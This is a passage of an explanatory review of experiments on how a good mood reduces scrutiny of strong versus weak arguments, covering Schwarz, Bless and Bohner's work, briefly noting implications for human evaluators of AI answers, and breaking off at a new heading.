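# Positive mood and reduced scrutiny of arguments

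## Mood, argument strength and how scrutiny is measured

In experiments beginning in the 1980s, social psychologists found that strong and weak arguments persuaded people in a good mood about equally well. People in a neutral or bad mood agreed with the strong arguments far more than with the weak ones.

The usual view is that a good mood makes people examine arguments less closely, but some experiments found that happy people examined them more closely. Psychologists have also offered three main explanations for why a good mood might reduce scrutiny, so claims about both the effect and its cause need some care.

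A mood, in this research, is a mild, lasting good or bad feeling that, unlike an emotion, is not about any particular object. In *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, Schwarz (2010) illustrates the difference with ordinary speech, in which people are angry "about" something but "in" a bad mood. Emotions rise sharply and pass, while moods can build up from several small events, each too slight for the person to remember as the cause. Someone who does not know where a feeling came from can easily carry it over to whatever comes next.

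Asking about a mood in too much detail can weaken its effect. Schwarz (1989), in *Feelings as information*, reports that when Keltner and Audrain asked sad participants to name the specific emotions they felt, the sadness affected their later judgments much less, apparently because naming an emotion leads people to look for its cause. A single broad question about how good or bad participants feel right now is a safer way to check that the experimenter has changed their mood.

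### Separating scrutiny from agreement

People can come to agree with a message by weighing its arguments or by relying on a cue, a feature other than the arguments that helps them decide, such as the source's expertise or popularity. According to two theories of persuasion, Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, people weigh arguments when they are both willing and able to. Schwarz, Bless and Bohner (1990) built their review of the early mood experiments, *Mood and persuasion*, on this idea because mood could plausibly affect either willingness or ability.

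Agreement alone does not show which way a person took. One reader may tick 6 on a nine-point scale after careful thought, another because the speaker seemed nice. The standard remedy is to write two versions of a message for the same position and pretest them until careful readers find one convincing and the other not. These are the strong and the weak arguments. The position is often one that the audience is inclined to oppose (a counterattitudinal message), which leaves room for agreement to grow. Half of the people in each mood then get the strong version and half get the weak one, and researchers use the difference as their measure of scrutiny:

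Argument discrimination = average agreement after strong arguments − average agreement after weak arguments

Suppose that people rate their agreement from 1 to 9, with these invented averages:

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Argument discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mood | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Good mood, case A | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Good mood, case B | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In case A the good mood adds one point for both weak and strong arguments, which is a level effect. Argument quality matters as much to the happy group as to the neutral group, so the extra point is not evidence about scrutiny. In case B the happy group's average over both versions is 5, the same as the neutral group's, so mood has no overall effect on persuasion, but discrimination between strong and weak arguments has disappeared. A researcher who tested only weak arguments would see a rise from 4 to 5 in both cases and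 could not tell whether the good mood had made people more agreeable or less careful.

Schwarz and colleagues discuss three ways mood might affect persuasion that would normally produce only case A. People may mistake their good mood for a reaction to the message. A good mood may bring pleasant associations to mind, which then attach to the message or the speaker. Or happy people may judge arguments more leniently. Leniency can resemble case B if happy people have a low standard and treat all arguments that meet it alike, so that they accept both strong and weak ones. It helps to ask participants how good the arguments were as well as whether they agree, because a lower standard should show up in those ratings.

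Experimenters usually supplement the agreement scores with thought listing. Participants write down what went through their minds, and coders count the favourable and unfavourable thoughts about the message. People who weighed the arguments should list more favourable thoughts after the strong version and more unfavourable ones after the weak version. Among people who did not, the mix should hardly depend on the version. The lists help because a mood that affected only the final answer would not change the thoughts. However, they are an indirect record, because participants write them afterwards and may partly be justifying an opinion they have already formed.

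Evidence from outside mood research gives some reason to trust discrimination between strong and weak arguments as a measure of scrutiny. Distraction, which makes an argument harder to follow, shrinks the gap in persuasion between strong and weak messages. Distracted people think of fewer favourable replies to strong arguments and fewer objections to weak ones.

Bohner used this design in a small field experiment in 1988, which Schwarz and colleagues describe. A woman approached 52 users of a public telephone in a German city and asked to make her call first. Half of them had just found a one-mark coin in the booth, which pretests had shown to improve people's mood. She gave half of the users a good reason (her boss would be in his office for only five more minutes) and the rest no plausible reason. Among users who had found no coin, 92% let her go first when she gave the good reason and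 39% when she did not, a gap of 53 percentage points. Among those who had found one, the figures were 75% and 50%, a gap of 25 points. Overall compliance was about the same with the coin (63%) as without it (66%), so the results showed no sign of a level effect. The pattern resembles case B, but with only about 13 people in each of the four groups, the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

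### Feelings as information

Much of this research is based on feelings-as-information theory, which combines two claims with different histories. The first is that people use their feelings as evidence about what they are judging, and the second is that they use them as evidence about the situation they are in.

First, people can use their feelings as information about the thing they are judging. Schwarz and Clore (2007) call this use of feelings central to their approach. Someone asked how satisfied she is with her life could consider her work, her health, her friendships and so on, but it is quicker to ask herself "How do I feel about it?" and report the answer. This shortcut works well if the feeling is a response to her life. If the weather caused it, she has mistaken it for information about her life, which psychologists call misattribution. Schwarz expects people to use the shortcut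 mainly when the question is about liking, when they have little other information, when the judgment is too complex to work out piece by piece, or when time and attention are short.

The claim is testable because it predicts that once people trace a feeling to an irrelevant source, they will stop treating it as evidence, even though they still have the feeling.

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published the first tests in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In one experiment, 61 undergraduates described a happy or sad event from their lives in a small soundproofed room. The sad memories lowered their reported satisfaction with life unless the experimenters had suggested beforehand that the room made people feel depressed.

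The other experiment, a telephone survey, became far better known. Schwarz and Clore recalled twenty years later, in *Mood as Information*, that they took numbers from the student directory, assigned them to sunny or rainy conditions and waited for suitable days. The sunny days were the first two of spring after a long grey spell, and the rainy ones came several days into the next spell of low cloud. The interviewer, pretending to call from out of town, asked 84 students how satisfied they were with their lives. In some calls she did not mention the weather. In others she first asked in passing how it was "down there", and in the rest she said that the study was about weather and mood.

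When the interviewer did not mention the weather, students rated their lives at 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy days. When the interviewer asked about it, the rainy-day students were as satisfied as the sunny-day ones. On sunny days the question made no difference. Schwarz adds that the question did not change the students' mood and only weakened its link with their answers. This counts against the main rival account of the time, that a bad mood lowers satisfaction by bringing bad memories to mind, because a remark about the weather should not affect those memories.

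The weather effect has turned out to be much smaller than first reported. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2012), in *Subjective Well-Being*, matched a large Australian household survey with weather records from close to the time of each interview, and compared each person's answers across interviews. A day one standard deviation sunnier than average added 0.012 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Even the difference between the best and worst combinations of sunshine, air pressure and wind in their data was only 0.32 points, compared with 1.71 in 1983.

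Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, describes the Australian effect as "basically zero", which understates a small but statistically reliable result. The post's more damaging point is that the original gap of 1.7 points is wider than the gap of about 1.5 between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. Lucas and Lawless, with a sample of a million Americans, looked for larger effects on unseasonable days and on days when the weather differed from the days just before, and found none. This weakens the defence that Schwarz and Clore picked days on which the weather was especially likely to affect people.

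Weather may also be a poor way to change moods. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, cites a study of 1,233 Germans in which weather was very weakly associated with negative feelings and not associated with positive ones. Other surveys do match the direction of the 1983 result. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier*, describes research by Liu, Zhang and Zhao on nearly 30,000 people in China, who reported slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days, and the review *How weather conditions affect well-being* cites a similar finding from a German study by Kämpfer and Mutz. Sunshine probably does slightly raise the life satisfaction people report.

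How much this weakens the theory is less clear. Simonsohn does not think it refutes the idea of mood as information, and he relays Schwarz's objection that the 1983 study was about misattribution, while the later surveys did not measure mood. The objection is reasonable, but it does not resolve the telephone study's problems. The study's 84 students were split across six combinations of weather and wording, which leaves about 14 per group. If the rainy-day deficit was largely chance, its disappearance after a question about the weather is weak evidence of misattribution.

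Support for the first claim therefore has to come mainly from other work, such as the experiment in the soundproofed room (also small) and the later misattribution experiments that Schwarz lists. Some also comes, unexpectedly, from the Australian survey. Feddersen and colleagues found that the weather had almost no effect on answers to nine narrower questions about matters such as job, health and free time, and that its effect on reported life satisfaction faded as people gained experience of the survey. This is roughly what one would expect if people rely on their feelings when a question is hard to answer.

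The second claim is that feelings affect how carefully people think. People tend to feel bad when something threatens them or goes wrong and good when nothing does, so a bad mood can signal trouble and a good mood can signal safety. People need to pay attention to detail when there is trouble, but can rely on habits and rules of thumb when they are safe.

Schwarz acknowledges that this claim came after the evidence. The 1983 results had suggested that sad people are preoccupied with explaining their mood, which should leave them less attention for arguments. But when Bless and colleagues tested this in 1990 with arguments for a higher student fee, it was the sad participants who scrutinized the arguments carefully. Schwarz and colleagues then broadened the theory to fit this result. Such a revision is legitimate, but the result that prompted it is only weak evidence for it, so the second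 claim needs support from tests that could have contradicted it.

### Three explanations and what they predict

The safe-environment explanation applies the second claim to persuasion. It holds that a good mood signals that nothing is wrong, so careful analysis seems unnecessary unless something else calls for it. Happy people, on this account, are still able and willing to weigh the arguments. By the same reasoning, a bad mood should make people more careful because it signals trouble.

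According to the capacity explanation, happy people might be unable to weigh the arguments even if they want to. People seem to hold more pleasant than unpleasant material in memory, and to connect it more richly, so a good mood brings many thoughts to mind and leaves less attention for the message. But bad moods might also take up capacity, since unpleasant events set people searching for explanations and depressed people do worse on memory tasks. Schwarz and colleagues leave open which mood takes up more capacity, though they note that laboratory sadness is mild and usually concerns events that nobody can now change, which gives people less to brood about.

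The mood-maintenance explanation, which goes back to Alice Isen and colleagues, is that happy people avoid mental work that might spoil their mood and do work they expect to preserve it. Scrutinizing arguments for something they oppose takes effort and is not much fun, so they skip it. The same people might scrutinize a message more closely if they expected to enjoy thinking about it.

All three explanations predict that happy people's agreement and listed thoughts will depend less on whether counterattitudinal arguments are strong or weak. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to change something else and see whether argument strength matters to happy people again.

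| The experimenter... | Safe-environment explanation | Capacity explanation | Mood-maintenance explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| tells people to attend to the arguments | Returns: the instruction supplies a reason for care | Little change: attention is still short | Returns, if the instruction outweighs the wish to protect the mood |
| gives people more time | Little change: there is still no reason for care | Returns: they can make up for the lost attention | Little change: the work is still unwelcome |
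| reminds people of the source of their mood | Returns: the mood no longer counts as a sign of safety | Little change: the extra thoughts are still there | Little change: the mood is still worth keeping |
| shows people a pleasant message | Little change: nothing calls for care | Little change: attention is still short | Returns: the work promises to keep the mood |

The predictions about instructions and time follow Schwarz and colleagues, who used them to distinguish a lack of motivation from a lack of capacity. These predictions do little to distinguish the safe-environment explanation from mood maintenance, since both are about motivation. Reminders and pleasant messages can distinguish the two. Schwarz directly states the safe-environment prediction about reminders, and the other entries in the last two rows follow from each explanation.

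The tests are less clear-cut in practice than in the table. Participants offered unlimited time may infer that the experimenter wants a considered answer, and so treat the offer as an instruction. A reminder can also fail, perhaps simply because happy people don't take up the hint. In a 1983 study, a question about the weather changed the answers of students in a bad mood but not those of students in a good mood. More than one explanation could also be true at once, since a happy reader could be both short of attention and unworried.

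The question arises for artificial intelligence because developers train and test their models partly on human judgments. People called evaluators score a system's answers or pick the better of two, and developers use many such judgments to adjust a model or compare it with others. A warm tone, meaning friendly, caring or encouraging wording apart from what the answer claims, might raise the scores of sound and faulty answers alike, which would be a level effect. Or it might narrow the gap between their scores, which would make the judgments a poorer guide to which answers are right. A change of mood may not be necessary, since Schwarz extends the second claim to other signs that a situation is benign, such as a speaker's smile. Unlike the weather, the warmth is part of the answer, so an evaluator who feels good on reading it may correctly identify where the feeling came from.

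## The student-fee experiments: happy listeners and weak arguments

The result that led Schwarz to revise feelings-as-information theory came from two experiments with German students. Bless, Bohner, Schwarz and Strack (1990) published them as *Mood and persuasion: A cognitive response analysis*. All 162 participants were women. In both experiments, the researchers put students in a good or a bad mood and then played them strong or weak arguments for raising student fees. They also varied what the students believed the task to be in Experiment 1, and whether the students had to do arithmetic while they listened in Experiment 2.

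### Recalling an event, then hearing a tape

The researchers presented Experiment 1 to 87 Heidelberg students as two unrelated studies. In the first, the students spent 15 minutes describing a pleasant or an unpleasant event from their own lives, supposedly to help compile a "Heidelberg Life-Event Inventory". The researchers encouraged them to relive the event and describe the feelings that came with it. In the second, the students heard a tape-recorded case for higher student services fees. The disguise made it harder for them to guess that the researchers were interested in their mood, or to discount that mood as an effect of the writing.

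A control group neither wrote about an event nor heard the tape. These students gave the fee rise an average approval of 3.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 9 (strongly approve), so the message argued for something students tended to oppose. On average, the control group recommended a fee of 48.44 Deutschmarks.

The researchers told some listeners that the study was about language comprehension, which directed their attention to how the message was presented rather than to its content. They told the others that it was about evaluating arguments. The first group gives the better test of what mood does by itself, because nobody had asked those students to judge the arguments.

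The recalled events changed the students' moods, but not by much. The researchers asked "How do you feel right now, at this very moment?", with answers from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). Students who had described a pleasant event averaged 7.0, and those who had described an unpleasant one averaged 6.1. Both averages are above the midpoint of 5, so the experiment compares cheerful people with somewhat less cheerful ones. "Happy" and "unhappy" are just convenient names for the two groups.

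### Agreement and listed thoughts

Schwarz and colleagues give the averages in their review. These are the results for students who thought the study was about language:

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval of the fee rise (1 to 9)** | | | |
| Happy | 4.6 | 4.7 | −0.1 |
| Unhappy | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| **Favourable thoughts (share of all listed)** | | | |
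| Happy | 14% | 16% | −2 points |
| Unhappy | 31% | 6% | 25 points |
| **Unfavourable thoughts (share of all listed)** | | | |
| Happy | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| Unhappy | 35% | 59% | −24 points |

The difference in approval between students who heard strong arguments and those who heard weak ones was 2.4 points in the unhappy group and practically zero in the happy group. The students probably started near the control group's approval rating of 3.3. Strong arguments raised the unhappy students' approval by about two points, while weak arguments left it roughly unchanged. Happy students' approval rose by about 1.3 points with either version, so weak arguments persuaded them more than they did the unhappy students, and strong arguments persuaded them less.

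The thoughts students listed fit the same pattern. Among unhappy students, the share of favourable thoughts was five times as large after the strong arguments as after the weak ones, and the share of unfavourable thoughts was smaller. Among happy students, neither share depended much on which tape they had heard.

Mood made no difference to how many thoughts the students listed, and about a third of the thoughts were neutral or irrelevant. Happy students evidently had plenty of thoughts, which supports the doubt expressed in the title of an earlier working paper on the experiment, *Happy and mindless?* (1989).

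The happy students' move towards the fee rise is harder to explain. More than half of the thoughts they listed were unfavourable, and only about one in seven was favourable. After the weak arguments, the happy and unhappy groups listed similar shares of unfavourable thoughts (50% and 59%), yet the happy students' approval was 1.7 points higher. Their thoughts about the message can explain why its quality made no difference to them, but not why they were persuaded. Something else about the situation must have raised their approval above the control group's level, unless the lists are a poor record of their thoughts. The experiment did not separately test what that might be.

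The fees that students recommended give a less consistent result. Among students with the language instruction, the unhappy ones recommended 54.00 marks after strong arguments and 48.75 after weak ones, a gap of 5.25 marks in the expected direction. Happy students recommended 51.11 marks after strong arguments and 56.43 after weak ones, a gap of 5.32 marks in the opposite direction. None of the proposed explanations predicts that happy people will prefer weak arguments, and with only about ten students per group, the reversal is probably due to chance. But chance could then also have produced the similar gap in the unhappy group. The approval ratings and the listed thoughts are much better evidence for the effect than the recommended fees.

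### Telling people to attend to the arguments

The researchers told the other students to pay attention to the quality of the arguments they were evaluating. Happy students who heard strong arguments now approved of the fee rise more than the control group did, while those who heard weak arguments did not. Unhappy students responded only to strong arguments under either instruction.

Schwarz and colleagues conclude that a bad mood does the same job as an instruction to concentrate on the arguments, and that either is enough to make argument strength matter. This is a fair description of which groups differed from the control group. It does not settle whether happy students had caught up with unhappy ones, and the recommended fees suggest that they had not:

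| Instruction and mood | Fee after strong arguments (marks) | Fee after weak arguments (marks) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, happy | 51.11 | 56.43 | −5.32 |
| Language, unhappy | 54.00 | 48.75 | 5.25 |
| Arguments, happy | 53.98 | 47.78 | 6.20 |
| Arguments, unhappy | 59.29 | 45.63 | 13.66 |

With the instruction to attend, happy students discriminated by about 6 marks and unhappy students by about 14. The instruction had increased discrimination by 11.5 marks among the happy students and 8.4 among the unhappy. It added almost as much for people in a bad mood as for anyone else, whereas it should have added little for them if a bad mood and the instruction were interchangeable. The remaining difference between the moods could be chance, because the numbers are noisy and the review compares each average only with the control group, but it would still be a mistake to say that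 the instruction removed the effect of mood.

Asking happy students to evaluate the arguments changed their conclusions but had little effect on the listed thoughts that were supposed to produce them. Among happy students given this instruction, favourable thoughts made up 19% of the list after both the strong and the weak arguments. Their unfavourable thoughts hardly differed either, at 48% after strong arguments and 54% after weak ones. Among unhappy students given the same instruction, favourable thoughts made up 37% of the list after strong arguments and 15% after weak ones.

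The article's abstract describes the students' thoughts as parallel to their attitudes. This is true for the language instruction, and for unhappy students throughout, but not for happy students who were trying to judge the arguments. They may have formed a quick overall impression that the case was good or bad and let it guide their answer, since the study was supposed to be about arguments. This would require much less thought than working through and replying to each point.

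The effect of the instruction is the main evidence in these experiments against the capacity explanation. The tape ran at a fixed speed, so students could not make up for slow thinking by taking longer, but the instruction still worked. Schwarz and colleagues therefore conclude that happy students lacked the motivation to weigh the arguments, not the capacity.

The reasoning is sound if the instruction made happy students think harder about the content. If it only made them use an impression they would have formed anyway, following it may have taken very little spare capacity. The flat thought lists make the second possibility a serious one, but they do not show that the capacity explanation is right. The dispute over that explanation depends mostly on experiments in which people could choose how long to read.

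An experiment by Innes and Ahrens suggests that the wording of such instructions matters. Elated participants distinguished between strong and weak arguments when they imagined that they had to lead a round-table discussion and introduce ideas on the issue. They did not when they read the message as if they had to present an appraisal of it to another group for class discussion. This is surprising, because appraising a message sounds more like scrutiny than introducing ideas does. Innes and Ahrens took their results as support for a motivational explanation, but Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge in their review that nobody knows why only one of the instructions worked. It is therefore hard to predict which reminders to be careful would help happy people.

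### Noticing quality without using it

At the end of Experiment 1, the researchers asked students to rate how strong the arguments had been, from 1 (not strong at all) to 9 (very strong). The strong version averaged 6.0 and the weak version 3.5, and mood had no detectable effect on these ratings. Happy students' approval of the fee rise had been the same for both versions, but they still rated the strong arguments higher than the weak ones, as unhappy students did.

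When asked to rate the arguments, happy students could tell good ones from bad ones, but the difference did not affect their opinion about fees. A student might recognise a reason for raising the fee as feeble and still come away a little more favourable to the rise. The ratings contradict the common summary of this research, which is that a good mood makes it harder to tell good arguments from bad ones.

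Schwarz and colleagues interpret the result similarly. They think happy students noted the quality of the arguments, "at least when explicitly asked", but did not consider it spontaneously when they formed an attitude. They add that forming an attitude probably takes more and deeper thought than rating the quality of a message. A listener can rate an argument by whether it sounded sensible. To change her opinion because of it, she also has to connect it with what she already believes about fees and decide how much it should count.

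Students rated the arguments after the tape had finished, and the review lists this rating last among the measures, after approval, thoughts and memory for the content. A happy student might have paid no attention to quality while she listened, then easily found the flaws from memory when asked. Or she might have noticed the flaws while listening and ignored them. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, although in both cases the information was available to her and played no part in her opinion.

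The apparent effect of mood also depends on how researchers measure argument discrimination. In the fee experiments, a good mood eliminated the gap in approval between strong and weak arguments, but the same listeners still rated the strong arguments as better. A researcher who had asked only about quality would have concluded that mood had no effect on scrutiny.

### Arithmetic during the message

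If unhappy students respond to argument strength because they think about the arguments, distracting them should remove the response. Bless and colleagues tested this in Experiment 2 with 75 women. They used the same procedure as before, but half of the listeners also had to solve simple calculations shown on slides while the tape played. Happy students reported an average mood of 6.4 and unhappy students 5.5, again about one point apart.

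Students who did no calculations showed the same pattern as before. Only strong arguments persuaded the unhappy ones, while both versions moderately persuaded the happy ones. Among unhappy students, the calculations eliminated the advantage of strong arguments and significantly weakened the link between argument strength and the kind of thoughts they listed. The calculations made no difference to either result among happy students.

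The calculations interfered with thinking while the message was still playing, and agreement changed as a result. This supports the idea that unhappy students told strong arguments from weak ones because they thought about the content, and it is better evidence than the thought lists in Experiment 1, which students wrote afterward.

According to the published abstract, the absence of an effect on happy students suggests that they were already thinking little about the message. This is limited evidence, because their agreement barely differed between strong and weak arguments, and the calculations could hardly have reduced that difference further. The result does count against the alternative that happy students were thinking about the arguments but judging all of them, strong and weak, more favorably. In that case, the calculations should have interfered with this favorable thinking too and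 lowered agreement with both versions. Apparently this did not happen, although a modest drop would be easy to miss with groups of nine or ten.

Every group in Experiment 2, including the students doing calculations, rated the strong arguments as better than the weak ones, so the calculations had evidently not kept students from hearing the tape. Unhappy students who did calculations therefore responded in the same way as happy students who did none. They could tell good arguments from bad when asked, but they didn't take the difference into account when deciding about the fee.

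This result gives the capacity explanation some support. The calculations took up attention and reproduced the whole pattern found in happy listeners, including the accurate ratings of argument quality. So the accurate ratings in Experiment 1 cannot show that happy students had attention to spare. But a lack of motivation could produce the same pattern, because people who don't bother to think about an argument are left with much the same superficial impression of it as people who have no chance to.

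### Why a level effect is not enough

Before these experiments, it was reasonable to expect that a good mood would only make people more agreeable. Researchers working from learning theory had paired words with pleasant or unpleasant experiences, including food, music and the start or end of an electric shock, and found that people came to like or dislike the words accordingly. A cheerful listener might come to like a fee rise in the same way, or mistake her good mood for a reaction to the proposal.

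Both accounts predict a level effect, but a level effect alone cannot explain the student-fee results. Averaged over the two versions of the message, approval under the language instruction was 4.65 among happy students and 4.2 among unhappy ones. If happiness had only added 0.45 points, happy students would have scored 5.85 after strong arguments and 3.45 after weak ones. Instead, they scored 4.6 and 4.7. They agreed with the strong arguments less than unhappy students did, which could not happen if good feelings only increased agreement. Researchers call such a result an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable (here, argument strength) depends on another (here, mood).

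Happier memories are no better an explanation. If pleasant associations had persuaded the happy students, we would expect their thought lists to be more favourable overall, but they were slightly less so. Averaged equally across the two versions of the message, favourable thoughts made up 15% of the happy students' lists and 18.5% of the unhappy students', while unfavourable thoughts made up 52.5% and 47%. Schwarz and colleagues allow that the pleasant associations might have concerned the speaker's voice or manner, and so would not have appeared among thoughts about the content. But such associations should have helped the strong message as much as the weak one.

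Laxer standards are the hardest of these explanations to dismiss, because happy listeners with standards low enough to accept weak arguments would accept both versions alike. The review rejects this explanation mainly because happy students rated the quality of the weak arguments the same as unhappy students did.

The idea that happy listeners have a lower bar for accepting arguments has two further problems. Such listeners should have fewer objections to weak arguments, but half of the thoughts that happy students listed after the weak version were unfavourable. And if both versions had cleared the bar, happy students should have agreed with each about as much as unhappy students agreed with the strong version. Happy students' approval was 4.6 and 4.7 for the two versions, against 5.4 for unhappy students who heard the strong one. This difference could be due to chance, so the ratings and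 the listed thoughts are stronger evidence against the idea.

These results don't rule out that good moods sometimes make people more agreeable. Schwarz and colleagues say that the explanations they rejected may hold elsewhere. The experiments on learned associations, for instance, worked best with things that people had no opinion about, and seem not to have changed attitudes to things that people already liked or disliked. Students disliked the idea of a higher fee before the tape began, which may be why their mood did not directly change their attitude to it.

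### Which mood made the difference

These experiments are usually described as showing that a good mood reduced scrutiny, but they are equally consistent with a bad mood increasing it. The control group did not hear the tape, so the other two groups could not be compared with listeners in a neutral mood. The working paper *Happy and mindless?* nevertheless concludes that strong arguments work better on people in a neutral or negative mood. The claim about neutral moods needs support from other research.

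In the other persuasion experiments that Schwarz and colleagues cite, happy people paid less attention to argument strength than people whose mood the experimenters had not altered. Schwarz also describes an experiment by Sinclair, using a quite different task, which suggests that both elated and depressed moods affect accuracy. Participants looked at scatterplots and estimated how closely two quantities were related. Those in a depressed mood were the most accurate, those in an elated mood were the least accurate, and those whose mood was unaltered fell in between.

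In the fee experiments, happy students in Experiment 2 gave an average mood rating of 6.4, barely above the 6.1 of unhappy students in Experiment 1, yet only the unhappy students responded to argument strength. The two samples may have used the rating scale differently, and a single question measures mood only crudely. But recalling an unpleasant event may still make people more analytical for some reason other than its effect on their mood.

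Some evidence suggests that people look for causes more after bad events than after good ones. In an earlier study by Schwarz, students described a positive or a negative event, and 38% of those with a negative event explained its cause without being asked, compared with 18% of those with a positive one. The explanations of negative events also came sooner, after about 10 words on average compared with 41. Bohner and colleagues found more causal reasoning after failure than after success on a supposed test of professional skills, whether the students believed that most people passed or that most people failed. Unhappy students in the fee experiments may therefore have spent part of their 15 minutes working out why something had gone wrong, and kept thinking analytically when the tape began.

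Schwarz would regard this explanation as compatible with his own, in which a bad mood makes analytical habits of thought easier to use and people then apply them to whatever comes next. But a writing exercise could activate the same habits even if mood played no part. One finding that favours mood, reported in the 1989 working paper, is that depressed students processed the message in the same way as students whom the researchers had put in a bad mood. The depressed students' mood did not depend on a writing exercise, though depressed people differ from others in many ways besides mood.

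Bohner's telephone-booth experiment avoids both difficulties, since finding a coin requires no writing and the comparison group was in an ordinary mood. A good reason made less difference to callers who had found a coin than to those who had not, as one would expect if a good mood reduces scrutiny. This pattern resembles other findings on helping. According to Schwarz, people in a low mood weigh the benefits and drawbacks of helping, while those in a good mood are relatively unaffected by them.

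However, this small experiment is weak evidence that the coin mattered. The reason made a statistically significant difference only to callers without a coin, but similar effects in the two groups could have fallen just on either side of the significance threshold. Showing that the coin changed the effect of the reason would have required a significant interaction between the two, which Bohner did not find.

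## What happy people judge by when they do not weigh the arguments

Strong and weak arguments persuaded happy students about equally in the fee experiments. People often guess that these students relied on a cue instead, such as the speaker's expertise. The elaboration likelihood model makes this guess more plausible because it assumes that cues sway people more when they work through the arguments less. The heuristic-systematic model allows for the same trade-off, but in that model people can also use cues and arguments together when the arguments alone don't give them enough to judge by.

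The fee experiments could not show whether happy students relied more on cues, because the researchers did not vary any. A happy listener who skips the arguments might also ignore who is speaking. She might judge by an earlier impression or how she feels.

### Mood while hearing and mood while judging

In the fee experiments, students gave their opinions right after hearing a short tape, so their mood could have affected how they listened, how they reached an opinion, or both. Bless, Mackie and Schwarz (1992), in *Mood effects on attitude judgments*, separated these two stages. They played the fee messages to students who thought they were helping pretest texts for a language comprehension study. Questions about the wording kept the students from forming an opinion on the fee as they listened, and the researchers waited 15 minutes before asking for one.

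Some students recalled a happy or unhappy event before the tape, which left time for the mood to fade before they gave their opinion. Others heard the tape in their ordinary mood and recalled the event just before giving their opinion. Schwarz and colleagues report the average approval of the fee rise, on a scale from 1 to 9:

| When the mood began | Mood | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Argument discrimination |
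|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing | Good | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Before hearing | Bad | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Before judging | Good | 5.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Before judging | Bad | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Being in a good mood before the tape made students less sensitive to argument strength, which shows that mood during listening is enough to produce this effect. Being in a good mood before judging had the opposite effect. Argument strength influenced all the students who had heard the tape in an ordinary mood, but it had significantly more influence on those who were happy when they gave their opinion. The fees they recommended followed the same pattern. Students who were happy while judging recommended 7.83 marks more after strong arguments than after weak ones, compared with 2.20 marks for those who were unhappy.

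Schwarz and colleagues think happy students were simplifying the task in both cases. A student who has already heard the message can answer by recalling an overall impression, such as that the arguments were pretty good. An unhappy student is more likely to go back over the details, including the less convincing points in a strong case, and so reach a more moderate opinion. Earlier studies of other kinds of judgment also found that people judge more extremely when they consider less information.

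If this is right, the happy students' score of 3.6 mostly reflects the attention they paid to the tape before the researchers changed their mood, and argument discrimination does not always measure how carefully people are thinking when they answer.

The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the reversal, so it needed a separate test. In Experiment 2, participants again received strong or weak arguments for something they were inclined to oppose. Half then rated the quality of the arguments, which gave them an overall judgment to remember. The other half were asked how many different arguments there had been, which took almost twice as long and made them go back over the details.

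Only then did the researchers change their mood, with a five-minute video. Participants watched comedy from *Saturday Night Live*, a film about corking wine, or a report on a summer camp for children with cancer. Their average moods afterwards were 7.2, 6.0 and 4.1 on a scale from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy), a much wider spread than in the fee experiments. These were the differences in agreement between strong and weak arguments:

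| Mood while judging | After rating the arguments' quality | After counting the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| Neutral | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Bad | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Happy participants discriminated most when they could recall a judgment they had already made, and not at all when they had only counted. Unhappy participants discriminated to the same degree after either task, as one would expect if they went back to the details each time. Participants in a neutral mood seem to have used whatever was available.

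Asking people to rate the arguments made only happy participants distinguish more between strong and weak ones. If the request had worked by making people think that quality mattered, much like the instruction to evaluate arguments in the fee experiments, it should have had this effect on unhappy participants too.

The remembered verdict differs from the usual cues because it is about the arguments. People who use it as a shortcut can therefore still give an opinion that depends heavily on argument strength, provided they took in the arguments earlier. The happy participants who had only counted the arguments agreed about equally with strong and weak ones (3.9 and 4.1), so they must have used something else. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that they used the number of arguments, but the experiment could not test this.

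### A list of donors

A better test of the trade-off gives people a cue and varies it separately from the arguments. Bohner, Crow and colleagues (1992) did this with a request for money in *Affect and persuasion*. They gave 64 people good or bad results on a bogus test of vocational aptitude, which left the two groups with average moods of 6.5 and 4.8 out of 9. Each person then waited alone in a hall, supposedly for another study. A woman whose name tag linked her to a local group supporting disabled students asked them for a donation.

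She gave either a strong reason (wheelchair ramps for university buildings) or a weak one (a separate library for disabled students). She also showed a list of either 2 or 19 contributors. The list was the cue, since a long one suggests that many people thought the cause worthwhile. The researchers had already paid everyone at least 5 marks in small change, so nobody had to refuse for lack of money.

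| List and cause | Happy: share who gave | Happy: average amount (marks) | Unhappy: share who gave | Unhappy: average amount (marks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list, ramps | 100% | 2.25 | 88% | 1.75 |
| Short list, library | 100% | 2.30 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Long list, ramps | 88% | 1.94 | 88% | 2.34 |
| Long list, library | 75% | 2.16 | 88% | 2.67 |

With the short list, the cause made a large difference to unhappy people and none to happy ones. The long list made unhappy people more willing to give, and to give more, but had no significant effect on happy ones. Unhappy people also remembered more details of the encounter. This is the reverse of the trade-off, because the people who paid more attention to the reason also responded to the cue.

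The result depends heavily on one group. The 64 people were divided among eight combinations, about eight in each, so the 25% of unhappy people who gave to the library when the list was short amounts to two people. In every other group, at least six of the eight gave. Happy people also could not have given more often when the list was longer, since all of them gave when it was short.

The amounts are more informative about happy people, who could have given more than they did. They gave about 2.28 marks on average with the short list and 2.05 with the long one, so there is no sign that the extra names encouraged them. Good moods often make people more helpful, so these people may have given because they felt like helping, without thinking much about the cause or the list.

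### Who the speaker is

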